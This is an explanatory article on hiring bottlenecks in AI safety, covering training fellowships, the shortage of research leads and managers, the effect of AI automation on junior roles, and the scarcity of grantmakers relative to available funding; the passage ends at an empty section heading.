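# Talent bottlenecks in AI safety, and why candidates struggle to show the judgement employers seek

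## How AI safety hires, and what counts as a talent bottleneck

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including catastrophes that could follow if people misuse very capable systems or lose control of them. It covers technical research on AI models, policy work, and the organisational work that supports both. The field is small and has grown fast. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025.

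Leaders in AI safety often say the field is short of people. A talent bottleneck is a role for which the shortage of suitable people limits what the field can do, even when money and ideas are available. Leaders most often name founders, grantmakers, research leaders, policy implementers and operations staff. Yet vacancies commonly draw hundreds of applicants, and people with strong records spend months applying without an offer.

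### Employers and the usual way in

Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR study AI systems and their risks. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own safety teams. Think tanks such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) develop policy proposals, and governments run bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the nonprofits rely on grants from a few foundations, which are also employers. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

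A researcher usually enters the field through a series of training programmes. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, a post from spring 2026, traces the route from an introductory course at BlueDot Impact to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering, then to SPAR, which pairs part-time researchers with mentors, then to MATS, and finally to a junior research job. MATS is a fellowship, meaning a fixed-term programme, usually paid and mentored, in which a newcomer does a project while more experienced people observe. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood. AI companies have begun to run such programmes themselves, and OpenAI scheduled a safety fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027.

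Fellowships matter to employers because they let someone trustworthy watch a candidate work. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They relied most on having worked directly with a candidate, or on a calibrated reference, meaning a recommendation from someone who has seen many comparable people and whose standards the employer knows. MATS has a stake in that finding, since it supplies such references. People who want to do something other than research have no comparable sequence of steps. Their typical route is to run a strong university group and hope an organisation hires them.

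### The scarce roles and the qualities employers ask for

Founders and heads of organisations start new groups or run existing ones. Grantmakers decide what a foundation funds, either by assessing proposals that arrive (passive grantmaking) or by spotting a gap and recruiting people to fill it (active grantmaking). Research leads set a scientific direction and supervise others. Research managers help them by supporting researchers' planning and progress, but don't necessarily direct the science. Policy implementers turn ideas into law, rules, standards or government practice. Operations and programme staff do everything from handling contracts to running fellowships. The field calls them, and others who do similar non-research work, generalists.

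Employers ask for much the same four qualities across these roles. Context is working knowledge of AI risk and of the field's organisations and disagreements. Judgement is the ability to make sound decisions when information is incomplete and no rule settles the matter. Epistemics is the field's term for habits of forming beliefs well, such as weighing evidence, stating uncertainty and changing one's mind. A bias for action is a tendency to start and finish useful work without waiting for instructions. Most employers also want mission alignment, which means caring about reducing AI risk, as distinct from knowing a lot about it.

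### How a post draws hundreds of applicants and stays empty

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Interviewees also described positions that stayed open for months, and employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire.

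Part of the reason so few applicants qualify is that they must meet several requirements at once. Suppose one applicant in ten has the necessary mission alignment, one in ten the context and one in ten the competence, and that these traits are independent. Among 670 applicants, the expected number with all three is 670 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.67. The real figure is probably higher, since people who care about AI risk tend to read about it, but the example shows how a few ordinary requirements can together rule out almost everyone in a large pool. This fits what employers report. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap* says that non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements, while research vacancies attract dozens who do. The post is based on its authors' hiring experience and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders,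 whose organisations it does not name.

80,000 Hours says the few people who qualify often hold several offers, so an employer's second choice may be much weaker than its first. Organisations also set a bar and leave the post empty if nobody meets it. IAPS received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it looked for someone to help run it.

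Other employers see more promising candidates. One hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who seemed immediately qualified to advance. That may not contradict the figure of zero to five, because candidates can look good enough for the next stage without meeting every core requirement. It is unclear how many of those candidates could have done the job.

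### Four situations that go by one name

People use "talent bottleneck" for at least four situations, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The simplest case is a shortage of people with the skill or credential. Employers would then get few applicants even after advertising more widely or offering more pay. This kind of shortage is easiest to establish for attributes that an employer can check quickly, such as fluent Mandarin or European citizenship.

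A different problem arises when many people apply but too few meet the bar. In that case, employers would largely agree on who the good candidates are, and people hired from just below the bar would do the job badly. The second sign would be stronger evidence, but employers rarely get to observe it because they do not hire those people.

An organisation may instead lack the capacity to absorb good people. It would turn away candidates it considers capable, and an extra manager would increase its hiring more than extra applicants would. MATS heard this from technical organisations, where each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls. A few larger employers could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

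Employers may also fail to recognise suitable people who have already applied. If so, assessors would disagree about the same candidate, weeks of observation would overturn the rankings from the application stage, and rejected applicants would go on to do similar work well elsewhere. Without tracking what happens to rejected applicants, outsiders cannot distinguish this problem from a shortage of people who meet the employer's standard, and employers cannot easily do so either, because both problems lead to many rejections and an unfilled vacancy.

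### The dispute over "talent gaps"

Members of effective altruism, the movement to work out how to do the most good from which much of AI safety grew, argued over these distinctions in 2018 and 2019. The disputed phrase came from 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). At the time, many members planned on "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job so they could donate. The article argued that direct work was often more valuable.

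80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) seemed to bear this out. Its 37 respondents, mostly leaders at a forum in Oakland, rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraints and 1.5 for funding constraints. Operations and management topped the list of skills they expected their own organisations to need. The most common answer for the movement as a whole was government and policy experts, picked by 23 respondents, but only seven wanted them for their own organisation. The survey's write-up warned that many answers were probably quick gut reactions. *Constraints on effective altruism* illustrates the difference between talent and funding constraints with two ten-person organisations that both want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, while the other has suitable applicants but cannot pay them.

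Many readers took the message to mean that capable people would find work easily. In February 2019, *After one year of applying for EA jobs* described a pseudonymous German medical graduate's 20 applications in twelve months, none of which led to an offer. It puts the total time at seven to eight weeks of full-time work, with up to 50 hours spent on a single research programme. The applicant had ranked 16th among some 6,000 medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. A commenter who logged about 101 hours on specific applications in 2018 did receive several offers, though mostly for fellowships and short programmes. *The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented graduates disillusioned.

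80,000 Hours had by then begun to retreat from the idea of a general talent gap. Its November 2018 article *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* argued that fields lack specific skills and almost never "talent" in general. Posts with narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily help. A typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an organisation three times keener to hire than average would turn most people away. The skills that the article listed as scarce in AI included field-defining research, running small nonprofits, and policy expertise combined with knowledge of AI risk, and leaders name much the same shortages eight years later.

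Another reply blamed assessment. *EA is vetting-constrained*, from March 2019, observed that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of capable people, and estimated that at least 10 to 20 budding organisations could have made use of both. Funders might have been holding to very high standards, or they might have lacked the staff to check whether newcomers met them. The author suspected some of both and thought the lack of staff was important. Grantmakers who responded agreed only in part. A manager of one fund reported receiving fewer applications than expected and having time to spare for assessing them, and saw more need for mentoring and for seeking out projects. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the diagnosis was roughly in the right direction, but said that the remaining projects needed more help with advice and focus as well as more checking.

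The best evidence from the period is Luke Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, which describes how Open Philanthropy hired research analysts through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed aligned with the mission. Twelve people took part in the trial, and the organisation hired five from the whole round, one of them without a trial. Muehlhauser considered the pool strong but the organisation's ability to "assess and deploy" it weak. The work was too poorly defined, and the training materials too sparse, to take on most of even the best applicants. In most cases the assessors could not tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Open Philanthropy had ample money and many candidates, but it lacked the capacity to absorb them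 and failed to recognise early who was suitable. This was one round for one unusual job, but few employers have published such a frank account.

### What the training programmes produce

By 2026 the field had built a large training system, mostly for researchers. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap* estimated that about 20 research fellowships, in technical and policy subjects, would produce between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows that year, compared with around 300 from roughly seven programmes for everyone else. Those seven programmes cover journalism, entrepreneurship, communications, government placements in the United States and Europe, and university organising, so few of the 300 are preparing for operations or for field-building, the work of bringing people into AI safety, training them and supporting them. The post also estimated that organisations hire five to ten field-building generalists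 a year through the existing programmes.

The research estimate extrapolates from data that run to late 2024, and it counts places rather than people. It includes both SPAR and MATS, and the usual route goes through both, so one person may be counted twice. Even allowing generously for double counting, the research programmes produce more fellows in a year than the whole field employed in 2025, by 80,000 Hours' rough count. The field could not hire most of them at once, however good they are. The comparison also comes from interested parties, since Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, used the post to launch a programme for generalists. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* records that their Generator Residency took 27 people in its first summer. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn, and both programmes are in addition to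 the 300.

### What employers say they need, and what they advertise

The broadest recent survey of employers is again from 80,000 Hours. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run AI safety organisations. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. Several respondents thought that, outside technical research, a course or fellowship gives enough context for a candidate who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience to be hired. The summary does not list the organisations or give the number of respondents who named each shortage, and it was published as a newsletter meant to encourage job-seekers. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a compatible finding from a smaller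 group, that employers want people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk, which is the kind of person BlueDot trains.

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Its staff tag each posting with the main skills it calls for, often more than one.

| Skill tag | Share of postings |
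|---|---|
| Research | 43% |
| Policy | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% |
| Operations | 19.2% (roughly 15% without strategy roles, which shared the tag until mid-2024) |
| Information security | 18.7% |
| Management | 14% |
| Strategy | 12.2% (postings after 1 June 2024 only) |
| Outreach | 6.9% |

The mix of skills sought varies by employer. The AI companies asked most often for information security, in 48.7% of their 645 postings, ahead of research at 37.1%. Nonprofits asked for research in 46.6% of their 440 postings, policy in about 30% and outreach in 21%. Leadership posts called mostly for management skills, and public-sector posts for policy skills.

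Research has the most postings in the overall table, although leaders say other roles are harder to fill. Both can be true because a posting shows that an employer wanted to hire someone, but not how long the search took or whether it succeeded. The board also omits jobs that organisations fill privately, which probably include many of the most senior ones, and it lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers promising.

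As of spring 2026, there was almost no public information on hiring needs at policy organisations, or at foundations other than Coefficient Giving. No incubator had reported whether it was short of promising founders, and nobody had published systematic data on the supply of leaders or a reliable count of everyone working in the field, from researchers to operations staff. A handful of people, chiefly at Coefficient Giving and MATS, wrote much of the available material, and writers on the subject reuse one another's work. For instance, when 80,000 Hours contrasts about 2,000 research fellows with 300 others, it is repeating the estimate by Kairos and Constellation.

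## Research leadership: more trained juniors than people to supervise them

Research organisations have less trouble than most finding applicants who meet their core requirements, but they lack people to supervise junior researchers. A research lead decides which questions are worth asking, which experiments justify the computing power they use and when to abandon a project. Someone has to make these decisions for each junior researcher until the junior can make them alone.

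The shortage of leads tends to perpetuate itself. Because each lead can take on only a few juniors, an organisation with few leads hires people who need little supervision, mostly those who have already run their own projects. It turns away juniors who would need a year or two of close guidance, so they miss the experience that would have made them leads. More money doesn't fix this quickly, because it doesn't give leads more time to supervise the juniors it pays for.

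### The arithmetic of supervision

Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 100 research leads, each of whom can supervise four juniors well, and that each junior stays for two years. The field would then have 400 junior places, of which 200 would open each year. The research fellowships projected at least 2,000 fellows for 2026, so there would be at most one opening for every ten fellows.

There is no reliable count of research leads, so the figure of 100 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If each lead supervised ten juniors, a heavy load, 500 places would open a year, or one for every four fellows. To open 2,000 places a year at four juniors per lead, the field would need 1,000 leads, nearly as many people as it employed in total in 2025. The real shortage is less severe than one place for every ten fellows, because the count includes some fellows twice and others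 who work on policy, and not every fellow wants a research job straight away. But there would be enough places only if about a tenth of the fellows counted were seeking one.

How quickly the shortage eases depends on how many juniors become leads. If one in ten of the 200 who finish each year becomes a lead, the field gains 20 leads, who add 80 places and therefore 40 openings a year. If half do, it gains 100 leads and the number of openings doubles. Shorter posts would also create openings, but the people leaving them would have less experience.

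The shortage of supervisors also limits fellowships, because many of their mentors are the same senior researchers whom employers need. Fellowships can work around the shortage for a few months at a time, which is enough to train a newcomer but not to produce a research lead.

### What employers told MATS

The main evidence comes from Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS in late 2025 with AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviews focused on technical work, and fewer covered governance.

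Interviewees at technical organisations described much the same loop. Even when they had funding for more staff, they worried that growing too quickly would overwhelm their senior people. They looked for researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute at once. A bad hire used up scarce supervision, so they also put a lot of weight on references from people they trusted.

MATS did not publish how many of the 23 reported a shortage of supervisors, or how many juniors each lead could manage. The finding is more credible because MATS trains junior researchers and gains little by reporting that employers can't absorb them. But it also helps MATS make the case for the longer programmes it raises money for and the research support staff it employs. The interviewees have an interest in the finding too, since a shortage of supervisors is a comfortable explanation for rejecting a good candidate.

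### Where supervision is not the limit

Internal headcount limits held back some larger employers. An extra research lead doesn't help a junior get a job there, because management must first approve another post. MATS treated these employers as exceptions and gave no number, but the largest AI companies could still matter a good deal, since one of them can employ more safety researchers than several nonprofits.

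AI companies also have safety jobs that are closed to most fellows because they require senior software engineering skill and knowledge of the company's own systems. These jobs are on implementation teams, which take ideas that research teams have tested and build them into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineers, so more supervision for juniors elsewhere would not make them available to fellows.

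An earlier MATS study, published in May 2024, began as a check on the common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The shortage was mostly at mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed people skills more than deep research insight. Organisations with fewer than ten staff usually had a founder with plenty of ideas and were generally limited by funding.

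Supervision probably limits hiring most at organisations that have grown too large for their founders to supervise everyone but are still too small to have trained their own leads. At the smallest groups, funding is more often the limit, and at some of the largest it is headcount.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In the 2024 study, MATS used 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others to sort the people technical teams want into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who run many tests quickly and learn from each one. Connectors link theory with experiments and come up with new research directions. Amplifiers can do useful research but are best at managing people and projects, and at communicating. The types are rough, and experienced people often combine them.

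| Type | Demand in spring 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | First choice of AI companies, small organisations and funders of independent research | Still the strongest preference, though employers expect AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Low, though somewhat higher in universities | Most technical organisations interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years |
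| Amplifier | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially for governance and for projects that span organisations |

The biggest change concerns connectors. In 2024 few employers wanted one, partly because a typical small organisation existed to pursue its founder's ideas and needed people to test them. One interviewee, asked about hiring another big thinker, said the ideas "would have to be really good". A commenter on the study objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking companies how many chief executives they want. The objection is strong because people who would start a new line of research often do so in a new organisation, and interviews with existing employers can't measure demand for them.

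By late 2025 employers expected AI to carry out more of the routine experiments, which would leave good new research directions in shorter supply. There is little reason to trust the timing of this forecast. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the impression was that it was right in direction. The 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs. The two studies also differ in size and scope, and the later one defines connectors slightly more narrowly, as people who create entirely new research paradigms. Some of the apparent change could come from these differences.

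The need for supervisors shows most directly in the demand for amplifiers. One contributor to the 2024 study said many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The same contributor estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. About 18 months after the study, Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, told the podcast *Into AI Safety* that finding amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

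In response to the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, said the team considered managers its most important hire at the time and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. The team had trouble filling the role because it wanted candidates with experience in a research or engineering setting, skill in managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for its own agenda. A contributor to the study predicted that Anthropic would relax these requirements if the shortage became severe, and noted that Google DeepMind already had separate people managers and research leads. Splitting the job this way is one of the few remedies that doesn't require waiting for juniors to gain experience.

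### Research taste

Employers say few people can lead research because few have research taste. MATS defines taste as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance, and has called it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill in technical work. Two researchers may be equally good at running experiments, but the one with better taste will choose experiments that settle an open question.

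Taste is hard to teach because researchers seem to learn it by making choices and seeing how they turn out. An experienced iterator predicts how an experiment will go before running it, and so finds out quickly when an intuition is wrong. Becoming one takes many experiments and enough contact with other researchers to know which results matter. Connectors develop taste more slowly. The 2024 interviewees thought that connectors sharpen their ideas by regularly arguing with experts, who are short of time and often work in places that outsiders can't easily enter.

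Juniors who carry out a lead's plan are productive but get little practice in choosing projects. They learn more if they choose their own, and are more likely to become leads themselves. But this takes up more of the scarce supervision, because they will waste months on poor projects unless the lead spends time questioning their choices.

Short programmes can only partly address this shortage. MATS acknowledged in 2024 that the necessary skills usually took years to develop, so it relied heavily on picking people who were already "90 percent of the way there". Iterators are the easiest to pick because their papers, code and test times are visible. Most interviewees thought the reliable way to identify a strong connector was through weeks of conversation with several experts.

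Even people with excellent research taste may not make good research leads. Several growing organisations told MATS that people with strong research vision seemed less able to compromise, and that they preferred to hire people who worked well with others and leave the vision to existing leaders. This is the impression of a few employers, not a measured correlation. If they are right, fewer people have both vision and the ability to compromise than you would expect from the number of good researchers.

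### Research managers

Cameron Holmes, who became a research manager at MATS's London office in 2025, explains in *About my Job* how managers and mentors divide the work. The mentor guides the research. The manager meets each fellow for about half an hour a week to review progress, question the plan, set goals and prepare for the next meeting with the mentor. The manager spends another hour or so per fellow, spread unevenly, reading drafts, sorting out logistics and helping with job applications. Managers also write up progress for mentors and check on fellows' wellbeing.

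Holmes has to make a conscious effort to challenge fellows, because too much support and too little criticism early on can lead them to run uninformative experiments. Challenging fellows is close to what a research lead does. But a manager without a deep technical understanding of the project can often help just by asking what the fellow is most unsure about, or why one task comes before another.

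Nobody appears to have measured how much of a lead's time this saves. In the invented example above, if research managers let each lead supervise six juniors instead of four, the field would open 300 places a year instead of 200. That would be a large gain for employers, but most fellows would still not find a place.

Research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI risk generally want to do research themselves, a preference noted in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd. The job also requires management experience and some familiarity with the research, and few people have both, though management skill is common in the wider economy. MATS found in 2024 that organisations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers who had little previous exposure to AI safety, yet too few were arriving from other fields and too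 few technical staff were moving into management. This suggests that the shortage is due to poor recruitment as much as to a lack of ability.

Whether a research manager needs a research background depends on what the job includes. 80,000 Hours states that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Holmes studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. MATS's current advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), asks for two to five years' experience across any combination of project, people or research management, technical research, policy and mentoring. It specifies that the research management is "not necessarily technical" and lists a PhD only as desirable. Applicants must know the basic ideas of AI risk. The pay is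 $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London.

Other employers want research managers with a more technical background. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which also runs a fellowship for new researchers, describes its ideal research manager as having a degree in computer science, mathematics or a similar subject. A technical background probably matters most where the manager advises on experiments or reviews code, and least where a mentor already does that. Experienced managers from other industries therefore have a realistic way into AI safety research, but they should check whether the job includes this technical work.

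### Does automation make seniority more valuable?

AI now does much of the work that junior researchers used to learn on. In the late-2025 interviews, some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices when AI-written code is badly designed and corrects it, while a junior often accepts it and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people who could choose research directions, judge results and direct AI systems. 80,000 Hours likewise expects growing reliance on experienced managers who can oversee AI output.

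Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the claim that AI is taking over execution. In June, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

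An outside assessment found that this was speeding up progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI probably accounted for most of the gain, mainly by assisting people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

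People still make the decisions that matter most, at least for now. In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but overall progress had only doubled. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so staff may overrate their gains. The gap may also exist because people finish tasks much faster without speeding up nearly as much at finding good research ideas.

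None of these figures compares senior with junior staff, so they don't directly show whether experience has become more valuable. They also cover AI development as a whole at one company, Anthropic, where safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. A small nonprofit with public models and a modest computing budget may see smaller gains and still need people to run its experiments. The best direct evidence on seniority is still what employers told MATS about code, which is plausible but anecdotal.

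Automation could also allow each lead to supervise more people, if AI systems review juniors' code and catch basic mistakes. But leads could instead give the routine work to AI agents and hire fewer juniors, which would raise output now and leave fewer people learning to lead. Employers' forecasts in the interviews point towards fewer junior posts.

The premium on seniority may not last, either. The share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months, so a 2025 forecast of two to five years may already be too slow. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Someone who starts a two-year junior post in January 2027 will finish after that date. An employer that expects OpenAI to succeed has little reason to use scarce supervision to train future leads. If OpenAI and its rivals take longer, employers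 that cut back on this training will still be short of leads and will have fewer people who could fill the gap.

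## Grantmaking: more money than people to assess it

A few dozen people decide which AI safety nonprofits receive grants, and how much. Coefficient Giving says it has more money than its staff can allocate well. Many outsiders find this hard to believe, because it seems that a foundation with spare money and a list of good organisations could just give them more.

### From proposal to recommendation

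In passive grantmaking, an applicant sends in a proposal and a grantmaker investigates it. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advertisement for its spring 2026 hiring round, describes an investigation as a focused research project on whether to fund something and how much to give. (GCR, or global catastrophic risks, is the division that covers AI and biosecurity.) The grantmaker reads the plan, questions the applicant and judges whether this team can carry it out. If the project looks good enough, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for someone else to approve.

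Grantmakers can also reshape a proposal. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, has described asking applicants to expand one part of the work and shrink another, or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Some renewals go through quickly because the organisation already has a track record. With others, grantmakers spend longer on the grantee's plans and help it find key staff. Hazell guessed that a third of the job was advising grantees, writing strategy memos, making introductions and hiring colleagues, rather than grantmaking.

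### From a gap to a founder

Active grantmaking starts without an applicant. The grantmaker studies an area to find what is missing, outlines an organisation that could fill the gap and looks for someone to found it. Once a founder agrees, the grantmaker arranges the money and helps the organisation start. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, lists several such gaps, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better ways to monitor the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer.

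Finding people to start a project that nobody has proposed takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing a proposal, because the grantmaker does work that an applicant would otherwise have done. A proposal comes with an idea, a team and a budget. Without one, the grantmaker has to learn the area well enough to know what it lacks, then approach possible founders, many of whom already have good jobs and will decline. The first grant to an untested organisation is also usually small, which raises the staff time per dollar further.

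Suppose a grantmaker spends 40 hours renewing a $2 million grant, which is $50,000 granted per hour of work. A first grant of $1 million to a new organisation might take 400 hours of research, interviews and persuasion, or $2,500 per hour. The grantmaker would move 20 times as much money in the same time by sticking to renewals.

The size of an early grant is a poor guide to its value, though. Coefficient Giving's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when a few students ran the programme as a side project. A founder with a strong reputation can also change the ratio greatly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

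### How many grantmakers there are, and how much money

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme heads, advisers and people in adjacent jobs raised it to between 70 and 90. If 30 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $33 million, compared with about $17 million for 60 people and $11 million for 90.

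Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, gave these figures in September 2026 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A mid-2026 job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, raised the possibility of spending "multiples of that amount in future years" across AI and biosecurity.

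More money could come from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* also cites a TechCrunch estimate of about $80 billion for Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching contributions from the company.

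Little of this money is available yet, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' promises are voluntary and revocable, and the share price had fallen below the offer price within a week of the listing, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million for research on how AI affects workers. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for funding.

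If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years and put a tenth of it into AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, well over what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Someone would need to decide how to spend it. Coefficient Giving is preparing to advise more of these donors and appointed a managing director for philanthropic advice in autumn 2026.

The balance between money and projects has shifted suddenly before. In 2023, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported that grantmakers, after years of having money left over, had begun to run short within a month or two. Someone who becomes a grantmaker because money is plentiful therefore takes some risk that it won't stay plentiful.

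### Muehlhauser's case for more grantmakers

In May 2026, Muehlhauser argued that AI safety funding was held up by a shortage of people who could find and assess ways to spend it. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from its main funder, Good Ventures, that year, and was advising dozens of other donors. A new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

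The team had also moved towards active grantmaking because it had received no good applications to fill some important gaps. To free up time, it closed a standing request for proposals on AI governance. Hazell, who saw the same pressure from the inside, remembered that proposals plausibly good enough to fund waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them.

Muehlhauser wrote the post to recruit for Coefficient Giving. Its dollar figures also measure how much money a grantmaker handles, some of which a colleague would have granted anyway. A better test is whether total grants rise when a team grows. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team roughly tripled its headcount over about a year, while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. This supports Muehlhauser's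 argument, but the team was assessing its own grants, and demand for funding was growing at the same time.

### Why well-known organisations still want money

The blogger Scott Alexander raised the most popular objection in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. If a reader can list $50 million of reasonable grants from memory, it is hard to see why a shortage of staff should leave money unspent.

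Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on people from the community for a month or two to assess applications. These assessors, who have sometimes included Alexander, direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Coefficient Giving could copy their method if it works, but if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

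Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving to avoid depending on one source. It may be able to do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving could do by spending it elsewhere. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or it may be waiting for staff to review its renewal. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

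Only the last two of Muehlhauser's reasons involve a shortage of staff. If Coefficient Giving doubled its team, an organisation would still have a funding gap if it wanted other donors or if its extra projects fell below the bar. So the gaps that outsiders notice are weak evidence either way about the staffing problem. Alexander's remedy looks right for the organisations stuck in the queue, since someone working part time could probably check a renewal. Another commenter observed that public funders in other fields routinely use outside reviewers in this way, though independent reviewers may be harder to find in AI safety.

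Muehlhauser answered that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's assessors were doing a different job. They respond to applications, whereas the people hired in the round, at least on Muehlhauser's team, would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. That is a fair answer to the dilemma, because a method can work for choosing among applicants and be useless for finding a founder. But it changes the original claim, because it implies that the millions that would sit in an account are mostly for organisations that don't exist yet.

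### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

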